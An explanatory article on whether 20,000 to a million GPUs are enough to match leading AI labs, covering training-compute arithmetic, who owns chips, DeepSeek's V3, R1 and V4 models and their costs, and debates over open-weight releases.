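# Open-weight frontier models and the claim that 20,000 to a million GPUs are enough to match the leading AI labs

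## The claim and the arithmetic of 20,000 to a million GPUs

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the billions of trained numbers that determine its answers, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. The developer cannot recall the weights once they are public. Meta made the practice common for large language models with its LLaMA series, which began in February 2023. Since 2025, most of the strongest open-weight models have come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, stays on computers that its developer or a partner controls, and users can reach it only through a service. In *Open Language Models*, the researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) reserves the term "open source" for models that come with their training data and code, which few of the strong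 open-weight models do.

The leading labs sometimes delay a model or limit who may use it, usually because they judge some of its abilities dangerous. Some defenders of open models argue that this only postpones what somebody else will build and publish, because anyone with enough chips, somewhere between 20,000 and a million GPUs, can train a model as good as the leading labs' own.

GPUs (graphics processing units) are chips that perform many multiplications at once, which is most of what training a neural network involves. A cluster is a set of GPUs, often thousands, connected closely enough to work on one model. Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment across an enormous body of text. Post-training then makes the model useful through worked examples, human feedback and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks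 and is rewarded when it succeeds. Inference, which means running the finished model for users, also requires GPUs.

### The argument in five steps

Written out, the argument goes as follows, with the cases that test each step.

1. Researchers at many organisations know how to train a frontier model, that is, one of the most capable models released at a given date. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, strong models from a cluster of about 2,000 GPUs, bear on this, and so does the dispute over distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs.
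2. Computing power ("compute") is the main barrier that remains. The test cases are companies that had plenty of it when they tried to catch up, such as Meta and xAI, now SpaceXAI.
3. Many organisations have enough compute or can get it. American export controls on chips exist to make this false for China.
4. At least one of those organisations will publish its weights. Moonshot AI did so with Kimi K3 in July 2026, and officials in Washington have debated a ban on Chinese open models.
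5. One lab's restraint, or its rules about who gets access, therefore cannot hold. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos tests this, as do the proposals to slow the whole frontier.

Lambert and Sebastian Raschka defend most of these steps in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for State of AI in 2026*. Lambert led post-training at the Allen Institute for AI and campaigns for American open models, and Raschka is an engineer who writes textbooks on building language models. Raschka expects no company to have a technology in 2026 that the others lack, because researchers keep changing employers and take what they know with them. He expects budgets and hardware to make the difference. Lambert says that training a model costs between $1 million and $100 million, which many people who want influence can raise. He says models will therefore appear all over the world, and the United States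 could keep them out only with a national firewall like China's.

Methods clearly spread between labs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, gives two examples in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, within seven months of its release, and several labs had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But the rich labs also read the open literature and can copy an open model as easily as anyone. A follower who understood a new method on the day it appeared would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would keep advancing in that time.

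The claim that compute is the main thing left is more doubtful. In the same conversation, Lambert says that human effort and organisational culture limit much of the work, and a cluster provides neither. Epoch AI does rank compute first, but if compute decides who can compete, a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute should fall short. Epoch AI concludes that it probably would, since better algorithms, borrowed ideas and distillation can shrink a tenfold disadvantage considerably but not remove it. And if compute isn't decisive, a new entrant will need more than chips. The argument works best if extra compute adds little beyond a certain amount, and many organisations already have more than that. It therefore depends heavily on where that amount lies between 20,000 and a million GPUs.

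Defenders of the claim have a good explanation for why developers would give away models that are expensive to train. Many American companies will not pay a Chinese firm for access to a model on its servers, for security reasons. Lambert reports that Chinese developers know this and release open weights to reach the American market, and he expects them to continue for a few years. Epoch AI notes, however, that Alibaba has leaned towards closed releases and that Meta, once the most vocal corporate advocate of openness, has wavered. The argument still holds if many developers stop publishing, because it needs only one to continue. But that developer has to be close to the frontier, and far fewer organisations are that close than can train a language model.

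The conclusion is the step in the argument that matters most for policy. Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, written while the White House was reportedly discussing an executive order on such models, argues that developers elsewhere would keep working under an American ban and that only a global agreement could limit them. "Training AI models is not magic," he writes, adding that access to building them has not yet fallen as the required investment has grown. Epoch AI similarly infers from its measurements that any frontier capability will probably be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. That delay may still be useful, for instance if defenders can repair software before attackers get the same tool. Whether compute is enough to catch up, how long catching up takes, and how open release then affects controls on dangerous capabilities are separate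 questions, so someone can believe that compute is enough and still think a lab's restraint worthwhile.

### From chips to training compute

Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. It is the product of four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of peak achieved × time

The Nvidia H100, the usual yardstick, has a peak of about 989 trillion operations a second (989 teraFLOP per second) at the 16-bit precision common in training. No run achieves the peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data, for one another and for repairs. Suppose a run achieves 40% of it for 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds. Then 20,000 H100s perform

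20,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.78 × 10⁶ ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

and a million H100s perform fifty times as much, about 3 × 10²⁷. The rental bill follows from the chip-hours: 20,000 chips for 90 days is 43.2 million hours, which at $2 an hour comes to about $86 million.

| H100s | Training compute in 90 days at 40% of peak | Rent at $2 per chip-hour | Power demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $86 million | 28 MW |
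| 100,000 | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $430 million | 140 MW |
| 1,000,000 | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | $4.3 billion | 1.4 GW |

The power column doubles the H100's 700-watt rating because a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips once servers, networks and cooling are included, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI compares a site of under 50 megawatts to the demand of Albany, New York, and one of over 1,000 megawatts to that of San Diego. A company can find a power connection of the smaller size in many countries, while one of the larger size is a major piece of national infrastructure.

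Some of these assumptions favour the claim. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that Chinese developers achieve 15 to 35% of peak in pretraining, and 20% or less in reinforcement learning, where much of the time is spent generating attempts. At 20%, the 20,000 chips deliver 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the same money. The assumed price of $2 per chip-hour is within Denain and Wu's range of $1.50 to $3.00, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. At $2.60, the run would cost $112 million on 20,000 chips and $5.6 billion on a million. Large blocks of chips at short notice may well cost more. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for one SpaceXAI data centre, with the power of about 300,000 H100s, and part of another.

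Time is the most flexible of the four numbers because training is easy to divide among chips. Lockwood (2026) explains in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* that each group of chips trains a copy of the model on its own portion of the data and shares the resulting updates with the other groups after every step. A run that takes a month on 10,000 GPUs therefore takes about three days on 100,000. Lockwood, who used to design AI training clusters at Microsoft, says that developers now often use extra chips to finish sooner, because weeks of round-the-clock supervision exhaust the engineers and because it is better to find out early if a run is going to fail.

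What an organisation can train depends on how long it runs its chips as well as how many it has. An entrant with 20,000 H100s could perform as many operations as a 90-day run on 100,000 if it ran them for fifteen months. Matching a run of the same length on a million chips would take more than twelve years, which is probably too slow to catch up with the leading labs.

The problem is that the claim covers a fiftyfold range, from a cluster that a well-funded start-up could rent to one that only a handful of the world's largest companies could build. The training compute of frontier models has been growing by four to five times a year, so a factor of fifty is about two and a half years of growth. Even if 20,000 GPUs were once enough for a leading model, they could be far too few now. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, reportedly took 25,000 chips and more than $100 million to train,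 according to an ACLU of Oregon essay on how centralised AI might become.

By most accounts, those 25,000 chips were A100s, the generation before the H100. Each had a little under a third of an H100's peak speed, so GPT-4's cluster was equivalent to about 8,000 H100s. Newer chips are faster than the H100, so GPU counts need to be converted to a common unit before they can be compared. Epoch AI divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The power needed for a given amount of compute has also fallen, from about 1.9 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at the end of 2023 to 1.1 at the end of 2025, based on OpenAI's disclosed electrical capacity.

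The conversion is crude because it uses only peak speed. The H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, has the same peak speed but slower connections between chips and less memory bandwidth. This is one reason Denain and Wu assume lower utilisation for it. Huawei's chips may also fall short of their rated speed in practice.

Lockwood records that in 2026 Microsoft pretrained MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model, on 8,192 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips in 459 hours, at about 20% of peak. That cluster was equivalent to about 18,600 H100s, just under the claimed minimum, but the run used only about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the total in the 20,000-chip example. The total was lower because the run lasted 19 days rather than 90, at half the utilisation assumed above.

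### The final run and everything before it

All of this concerns the final run, which produces the released model. Before that run, a developer also pays for smaller experiments, failed runs, synthetic data generation and models it never releases. Denain and Wu compared the two kinds of spending at three companies. For OpenAI, they used reported figures for 2024. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their spending on research compute when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Because both companies publish most of their models, Denain and Wu could estimate the cost of the final runs separately.

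| Developer | Spending on research compute | Share that went on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The $86 million run on 20,000 H100s implies a research programme of about $380 million at MiniMax's ratio and $900 million at OpenAI's. A developer doing one such 90-day run a year would need 22,000 to 51,000 H100s working on research all year. For the million-GPU run, it would need 1.1 to 2.6 million. These conversions are rough, because the ratios measure spending and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do. They also leave out inference, which took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. An open-weight developer can avoid some of that cost because other companies will host its model.

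A defender of the claim can fairly reply that a follower should not have to repeat the leaders' exploration. Once the leaders have shown that something works, others can go straight to it, so final runs should make up a larger share of their spending. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai, whose share is close to OpenAI's, does not. MiniMax's share also drops to about 12% when Denain and Wu leave out its video models. They call the evidence inconclusive, which seems right with three companies and wide margins of error on each. The figures do rule out the idea that a follower spends little on anything but the final run, since both Chinese companies, each well behind the frontier, still spent most of their research compute on other things.

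Lambert says it takes roughly $100 million to create open models that are half a generation to a generation behind the best closed ones. That is close to the rental cost of the 20,000-chip run. The ATOM Project, the campaign Lambert founded in 2025 to revive American open models, also aims for leadership among open models. It estimates that the United States needs several clusters of 10,000 or more H100-class GPUs to achieve this, and warns that spreading the same money across many small projects would not work because each would have too few chips in one place. Ten thousand H100s is half the low end of the claimed range. Neither estimate supports the stronger claim that such a cluster can match the leading labs.

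### Who has the chips

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI calculates that the share owned by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that all Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's total, or roughly a million H100-equivalents. This estimate excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad.

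Most leading labs rent their chips, so a count of chip owners misses them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading labs were using at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference combined: OpenAI 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's lab about a million and SpaceXAI 615,000. The margins of error are wide, especially for the labs inside Google and Meta, whose parent companies also use chips for advertising and, in Google's case, rent them out.

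At the end of 2025, seven companies had access to at least a million GPUs: the five big owners, plus OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent largely from those five. SpaceXAI was due to join them during 2026. All eight are American. No single site had a million GPUs in late May 2026. The largest, Meta's Prometheus, had about 760,000. Epoch AI expected Prometheus, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, each to reach about a million between July and November. A company can spread one training run over several sites, as Microsoft intends to do, but this is harder than using a single site.

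The companies with at least 100,000 GPUs also include the cloud companies CoreWeave and Fluidstack and the Chinese company Alibaba, whose Zhangbei data centre reached about 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026. China's total is large enough that a few more companies there could have this many, so a reasonable estimate is between twelve and twenty companies worldwide.

Fleets of at least 20,000 H100-equivalents are harder to count, because nobody tracks clusters of that size completely. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) lists several: Tesla with about 66,000 H100-equivalents, the American cloud company Voltage Park with 24,000 H100s, and Germany's public supercomputer JUPITER with 23,536 chips of the same generation. The French developer Mistral has 13,800 newer chips, equivalent to over 30,000 H100s, and Deutsche Telekom has 10,000 in Munich, equivalent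 to over 20,000. Excluding the five big owners, China and SpaceXAI, about 4 million H100-equivalents remain, enough for at most 200 such fleets. The chips are unevenly divided among their owners, so the true number is probably several dozen.

| H100-equivalents | Companies that own or rent that many | States |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | Seven at the end of 2025, probably eight by late 2026, all American | None |
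| 100,000 | About twelve to twenty | None running; several installing or planning |
| 20,000 | Probably several dozen | Germany and the United States, through public supercomputers |

Governments have announced much larger clusters than they have built. South Korea has announced a national programme of 260,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, and HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, has announced up to 600,000. In the United States, Argonne National Laboratory is installing 110,000. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, was due to open a site of about 250,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026, but its user is OpenAI. Announced totals also overstate current capacity. Of the roughly two million chips in Nvidia's Grace-Blackwell line that Air Street Press tracks, owners had switched on just under 5% by July 2026, and about 80% existed only as announced plans. The delays come from power,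 land, cooling, permits and debt.

The other way to get compute is to rent it, which is why the defenders say so many organisations could get enough. More than half of the world's AI compute was outside the five leading labs at the end of 2025. An entrant with a few hundred million dollars could rent some of it, but would have to outbid others, and OpenAI and Anthropic have been expanding faster than the industry as a whole. In *Open-source AI without Jensen*, written in November, Lambert (2026) gives the shortage of compute as one reason why open models remain far from their long-term promise of cheap intelligence for everyone. The same month, in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026), he told an audience at Cornell that complete post-training at the frontier was "rapidly becoming less accessible" because of the resources it takes. He thinks money and commitment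 can solve this, but he is noticeably less confident about access than in his July essay.

### What a frontier run used in 2026

The best-documented large training run of the year is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September. OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and called it its largest run so far, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The chips were Grace-Blackwells, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). (The article applies the 100,000 figure to server racks, which hold 72 GPUs each, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was clearly counting GPUs.) The site is due to have 450,000 GPUs when complete, which Epoch AI puts at about a million H100-equivalents. At that ratio, Astra's cluster was equivalent to about 225,000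 H100s, or somewhat more.

This puts the leading run of 2026 within the claimed range, but at more than eleven times the lower end of 20,000 GPUs. If the run lasted 90 days at 40% of peak throughput, it used about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An entrant with 20,000 H100s would therefore have about a tenth of the leader's compute. Epoch AI examined roughly this case, in which clever methods help a good deal but probably are not enough to match the leader.

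Lockwood would object that cluster size matters less than it appears to. OpenAI's very large GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, disappointed and was withdrawn by July, while the company's first reasoning model, which he infers was trained on a smaller and older machine, was widely admired. He concluded in May 2026 that better models no longer require bigger supercomputers, and that the giant sites now opening mostly reflect decisions made when GPT-4 was new. Four months later, OpenAI released Astra, the product of its largest training run yet. This makes it hard to argue that the leading labs have stopped finding scale useful, though it doesn't refute him outright, since a company can use 100,000 chips to train a model faster rather than to train a much larger one.

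The number of GPUs needed to match the leading labs is also rising. The record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since 2024. When Epoch AI introduced its database of such sites, it projected that on current trends the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in September 2026 that 400,000 GPUs were to follow the 100,000 that trained Astra. By the conversion used above, those 400,000 would equal about 900,000 H100s, close to the top of the range. If an entrant orders the equivalent of 20,000 H100s to match Astra, the leaders' next run could have used 45 times as many by the time the entrant has installed its chips and trained on them.

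## DeepSeek V3 and R1: a strong model from about 2,000 GPUs

DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer. It released V3, a general language model, on 26 December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, on 20 January 2025. Both had open weights and came close to the best American models on well-known tests. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million. Many people concluded that frontier AI needed far fewer chips than they had thought, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%.

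*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) draws a similar conclusion. It compares DeepSeek's 2,048 GPUs with the tens or hundreds of thousands in rival clusters, and credits efficient design with "leveling the playing field for smaller teams". DeepSeek's cluster had about a tenth of the 20,000 GPUs at the low end of the claim. If V3 really matched the leading labs, an entrant needs fewer than 20,000.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

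The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the figure of about 2,000 GPUs. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which have slower connections between chips than H100s. Pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or about 54 days. Extending the length of text the model could handle took another 119,000 GPU-hours, and post-training took 5,000. The total was 2.788 million GPU-hours, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

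A common rule of thumb helps to check this. Training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the model's trained numbers) for each token, which is a word or word fragment: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters afterwards. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

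At their 16-bit peak, the chips could have performed about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in the pretraining hours, so DeepSeek achieved roughly 35% of the peak. That is quite believable, though at the top of the range that Denain and Wu assume for Chinese developers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gets similar figures from standard scaling formulas, which predict 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours for a model of V3's size. V3 followed the same scaling laws as earlier models. The token count is the main number that outsiders have to take on trust.

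So the final run probably cost about what DeepSeek said. But the $5.6 million leaves out all the earlier research and the experiments on architecture, algorithms and data, as DeepSeek acknowledges in its report. The figure is a notional rent for the chips, so it also excludes the cost of buying them and paying the staff. V3 learned some of its reasoning from examples written by an in-house version of R1, and the 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training are far too few to include training that model as well. If DeepSeek's final run made up the same share of its research compute as at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, the whole programme cost between $25 million and $58 million.

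### How V3 saved compute

Most of the saving came from a design called mixture of experts. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which lets a token draw on the tokens before it, and a feed-forward network, which holds most of the parameters. In an ordinary "dense" model, every token passes through the whole network. V3 divides most of its feed-forward networks into many small ones, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores, and to a shared part that every token uses. The layer then adds up the results, with the experts' outputs weighted by score. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but each token uses only 37 billion.

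A dense model with 671 billion parameters would have needed 18 times as much compute to train on the same text, about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is what 20,000 H100s deliver in the 90-day example above. This comparison overstates V3's efficiency, because a dense model of that size would probably have been better. A fairer comparison is with Llama 3.1 405B, a dense open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024, which performs about eleven times as many operations per token as V3. V3 scored about the same on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge (88.5% against 88.6%), and higher on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions (59.1% against 51.1%).

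Mixture of experts predates DeepSeek, and it has two practical problems. If the router favours a few experts, the chips that hold them have too much work while the others sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty to the training objective to even out the load, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added a small adjustable number to each expert's score, and after every training step lowered it for the busy experts and raised it for the underused ones. The other problem is that tokens have to travel between the chips that hold their experts. On DeepSeek's cluster, the chips would have spent about as long communicating as computing. DeepSeek limited each token to four servers and scheduled the transfers to happen while the chips were computing something else.

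DeepSeek also compressed the model's attention memory. While generating text, a model stores sets of numbers called keys and values for every earlier token in every layer, to avoid recomputing them. This store grows with the length of the text and can fill a chip's memory. V3 multiplies each token's data by a matrix that shrinks it to a short vector, stores that vector and a small one that encodes position, and recovers the keys and values from them when needed. This mainly makes V3 cheaper to run, so it does little to explain the $5.6 million figure, but it helps a great deal in reinforcement learning, where the model writes an enormous number of answers.

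The third saving was 8-bit arithmetic. Most developers trained with 16-bit numbers. Halving the bits saves memory and can in theory double the speed of a multiplication. But 8 bits cover a narrow range, so one unusually large value can ruin the precision of every number that shares its scale. DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scale, moved running totals to higher precision at regular intervals, and kept the most sensitive parts of the model, such as attention and the router, at 16 or 32 bits. It tested the method by training two smaller models on about a trillion tokens each, and their prediction error stayed within 0.25% of that of 16-bit versions.

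In practice the gain was probably well short of double. The 35% calculated above is a share of the 16-bit peak, and a good 16-bit run on H100s can also reach that share. It looks as if 8-bit arithmetic and careful scheduling mostly made up for the H800's slow connections, while mixture of experts reduced the amount of computation needed.

### How R1 learned to reason

In September 2024, OpenAI showed with a preview of its o1 model that reinforcement learning could produce much better reasoning, but it did not publish its method. DeepSeek published a method for doing this in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

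The starting point was V3 after pretraining only. DeepSeek gave it problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a definite result or code that has to pass a set of tests. For each problem the model wrote 16 answers. The program rewarded an answer for being correct and for following the required format. DeepSeek then compared each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

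Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and four of the sixteen are correct. The correct answers then have an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with a limit on how much the model can change at each step. The model learns nothing from a problem it always solves or never solves. The older method, PPO, needs a second model of similar size to estimate how well an answer is going. Comparing answers within a group makes that second model unnecessary.

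During this training, R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. DeepSeek showed it no worked examples of reasoning in this stage. Over the 10,400 training steps, its answers grew longer, and words associated with checking one's work, such as "wait" and "mistake", became five to seven times as frequent. But V3 had given it a good start, because V3's pretraining data included a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not include those answers on purpose.

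R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained V3 on a few thousand readable examples, applied reinforcement learning, and used the resulting model to write about 600,000 correct solutions. It added 200,000 examples of other tasks, trained V3 on the combined set, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

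DeepSeek reports that all this took 147,000 GPU-hours on 512 H800s, or $294,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. That is about 5% of the cost of V3. The figure excludes V3 itself and trial runs on a smaller model.

### Scores against the closed models of the day

DeepSeek published the following scores, in per cent. It ran the tests itself on every model except o1, for which it used OpenAI's results because o1 was hard to access from mainland China. MATH-500 is another set of mathematics problems, SWE-bench Verified consists of real bugs in software projects, and SimpleQA consists of short factual questions.

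| Benchmark | GPT-4o (May 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) | OpenAI o1 (December 2024) | DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 87.2 | 88.3 | 88.5 | 91.8 | 90.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.9 | 65.0 | 59.1 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| MATH-500 | 74.6 | 78.3 | 90.2 | 96.4 | 97.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 9.3 | 16.0 | 39.2 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.8 | 50.8 | 42.0 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
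| SimpleQA | 38.2 | 28.4 | 24.9 | 47.0 | 30.1 |

V3 was far ahead of both closed models in mathematics, partly because of the examples from R1. It trailed Claude by almost nine points on fixing software bugs and six on science, and it answered fewer factual questions correctly than either model. The version of GPT-4o in the table was seven months old when V3 came out. The Claude version was two months old, but Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the first half of 2024 or slightly earlier.

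R1 came closer, matching o1 in mathematics and at fixing software bugs and falling slightly behind in science. When R1 was released, the full version of o1 was about a month old and the preview four months old, so DeepSeek was very near the best released models in reasoning. R1 also tied for first with o1 and a Google model on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers, after the site adjusted for style. R1 was much weaker than o1 in factual knowledge, scoring 30% against 47%.

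### Amodei's reply

The best-known response came within days from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He accepted DeepSeek's figures and called V3's engineering innovative, but he did not think it had changed the economics of AI. Amodei was not neutral, since his company competes with DeepSeek and the essay argues for stricter controls on selling chips to China, but he gives numbers that others can check.

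Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model of fixed quality falls about fourfold a year, as developers improve their algorithms and use hardware more efficiently. The American models that V3 resembled were most of a year old, so by the end of 2024 an equally good model should have cost a quarter to a third as much. V3 was also somewhat worse, which he estimated was worth another factor of two in training cost. On trend, it should therefore have cost about an eighth as much as those models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's", he wrote, so DeepSeek was "on-trend at best". He concluded that DeepSeek had nearly matched American models seven to ten months older, for a good deal less money.

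For $5.6 million to be an eighth of Sonnet's cost, Sonnet must have cost about $45 million, which his phrase just about allows. If it cost $30 million, V3 was more expensive than the trend predicts. The comparison also depends heavily on the assumption that costs fall fourfold a year. A 2020 paper from Amodei's team had estimated 1.68-fold a year, but it ignored improvements in hardware, and he believed the estimate was out of date. At that slower rate, V3 would have been well ahead of the trend. GPT-4, which came out 21 months before V3, provides another check. It reportedly cost more than $100 million, though that figure may include expenses that DeepSeek left out. If costs fell fourfold a year, $100 million would have become about $9 million by the time V3 came out. V3 cost less than that and was clearly better than the original GPT-4. DeepSeek was probably near the curve and possibly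 somewhat ahead of it. Its saving was far smaller than the hundredfold that some people inferred from comparing $6 million with the billions that American companies spend in total.

Amodei also argued that a developer that halves the cost of training can build either the same model for half the money or a better one for the same money, and that the leading labs choose the better model because it is so valuable. They would therefore use DeepSeek's published methods in their own, much larger training runs. This seems right, and it is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to catch up through efficiency.

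He also compared the companies' total resources. According to press reports he could not confirm, DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion. He thought the major American labs had only two or three times as many. The V3 run used 0.6% of the 438 million chip-hours that 50,000 chips provide in a year. If the reports were correct, DeepSeek's total was within the range of 20,000 to a million GPUs, even though it trained V3 on only 2,048.

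R1 impressed Amodei less. He argued that labs had only just begun to spend money on reinforcement learning, so spending $1 million instead of $100,000 still bought a huge improvement. Any company with a strong pretrained model could therefore produce good reasoning until the leaders scaled up. DeepSeek's $294,000 for R1 fits this account well, as does its admission that it did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests take too long to run. Amodei does not mention R1-Zero, which was arguably the more important result for followers. It gave them a complete method that needed no human examples of reasoning, only a good base model and problems with checkable answers.

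### What DeepSeek did next

DeepSeek (2025) lists six further releases in the V3 and R1 series between March and December of that year. Its next new generation, V4, appeared on 24 April 2026. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The same rule of thumb gives

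6 × 49 × 10⁹ × 33 × 10¹² ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

which is about three times V3's total. On V3's chips, at V3's rate, it would take 7.9 million GPU-hours and cost about $16 million. A cluster of 20,000 H100s at 40% of peak could do it in two weeks. The calculation leaves out post-training, which had become more elaborate: DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields with reinforcement learning, and then trained a single model to imitate all of them.

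V4 came out sixteen months after V3. If frontier training compute kept growing by a factor of four to five a year, it grew six- to ninefold in that time, while DeepSeek's grew threefold. GPT-6 Astra, released five months after V4, took an estimated 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, about seventy times the compute used to pretrain V4-Pro. The difference in hardware widened, as Amodei had expected. He thought the next generation of clusters would widen it, partly because of export controls.

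DeepSeek advertised V4's performance as "rivaling the world's top closed-source models" (Fortune, 2026), but in its technical paper it estimated that V4-Pro was three to six months behind in reasoning. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing body, found a larger gap. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published in May 2026, put V4 about eight months behind and roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.

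The two estimates differ because they used different tests. On three mathematics competitions V4 scored 96 or 97%, close to the 96 to 100% of GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison. V4 did much worse on tests that DeepSeek had not featured in its own report, scoring 44% against 78% at rewriting programs in another programming language, 46% against 79% on abstract puzzles, and 32% against 71% on hard cybersecurity challenges. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, which limits the room for an American agency to favor American models, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. Its result is also a reason for caution about the V3 and R1 scores in the table above, because DeepSeek chose those tests.

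V4 cost less to use than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. This was an improvement, since CAISI had concluded in its earlier review, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, that DeepSeek's models lagged on cost as well as performance.

DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash in September 2026. The company says the model beats Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on some tests, according to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026). But DeepSeek had also claimed wins on some tests for V4 before CAISI examined it.

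DeepSeek no longer looks like a company that can manage on very little money. By November 2026 it had raised 105.5 billion yuan (about $15 billion), more than 2,500 times the cost of the V3 run, according to TMTPost's *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？*. The lead investors were the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL. DeepSeek's founders presumably know better than anyone how far efficiency can take them, and they have decided that they need a lot of money too.

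### The past frontier and the present one

V4-Flash, the smaller version of V4, is the best evidence that efficiency keeps improving. It has 13 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 32 trillion tokens, which took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter less than V3. In DeepSeek's internal tests, its base model still beat the base model of V3.2, the last of the V3 series, on most benchmarks. A follower can therefore reach a fixed level of ability with less compute every year. Followers also learn from the leaders, as DeepSeek did when o1 showed that reinforcement learning was worth trying.

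Matching the newest models is much harder, because the leaders' efficiency improves too. To make up a seventyfold difference in compute, a follower would need methods seventy times as efficient as the leaders'. At the fourfold yearly improvement Amodei estimates, that would take about three years, and the leaders would have to make no progress in that time. DeepSeek's measured lag is far shorter, so compute cannot be all that matters. The comparison also leaves out any compute DeepSeek used for post-training. But the lag has not clearly shrunk. Amodei put V3 seven to ten months behind, and CAISI, using a different method, put V4 eight months behind.

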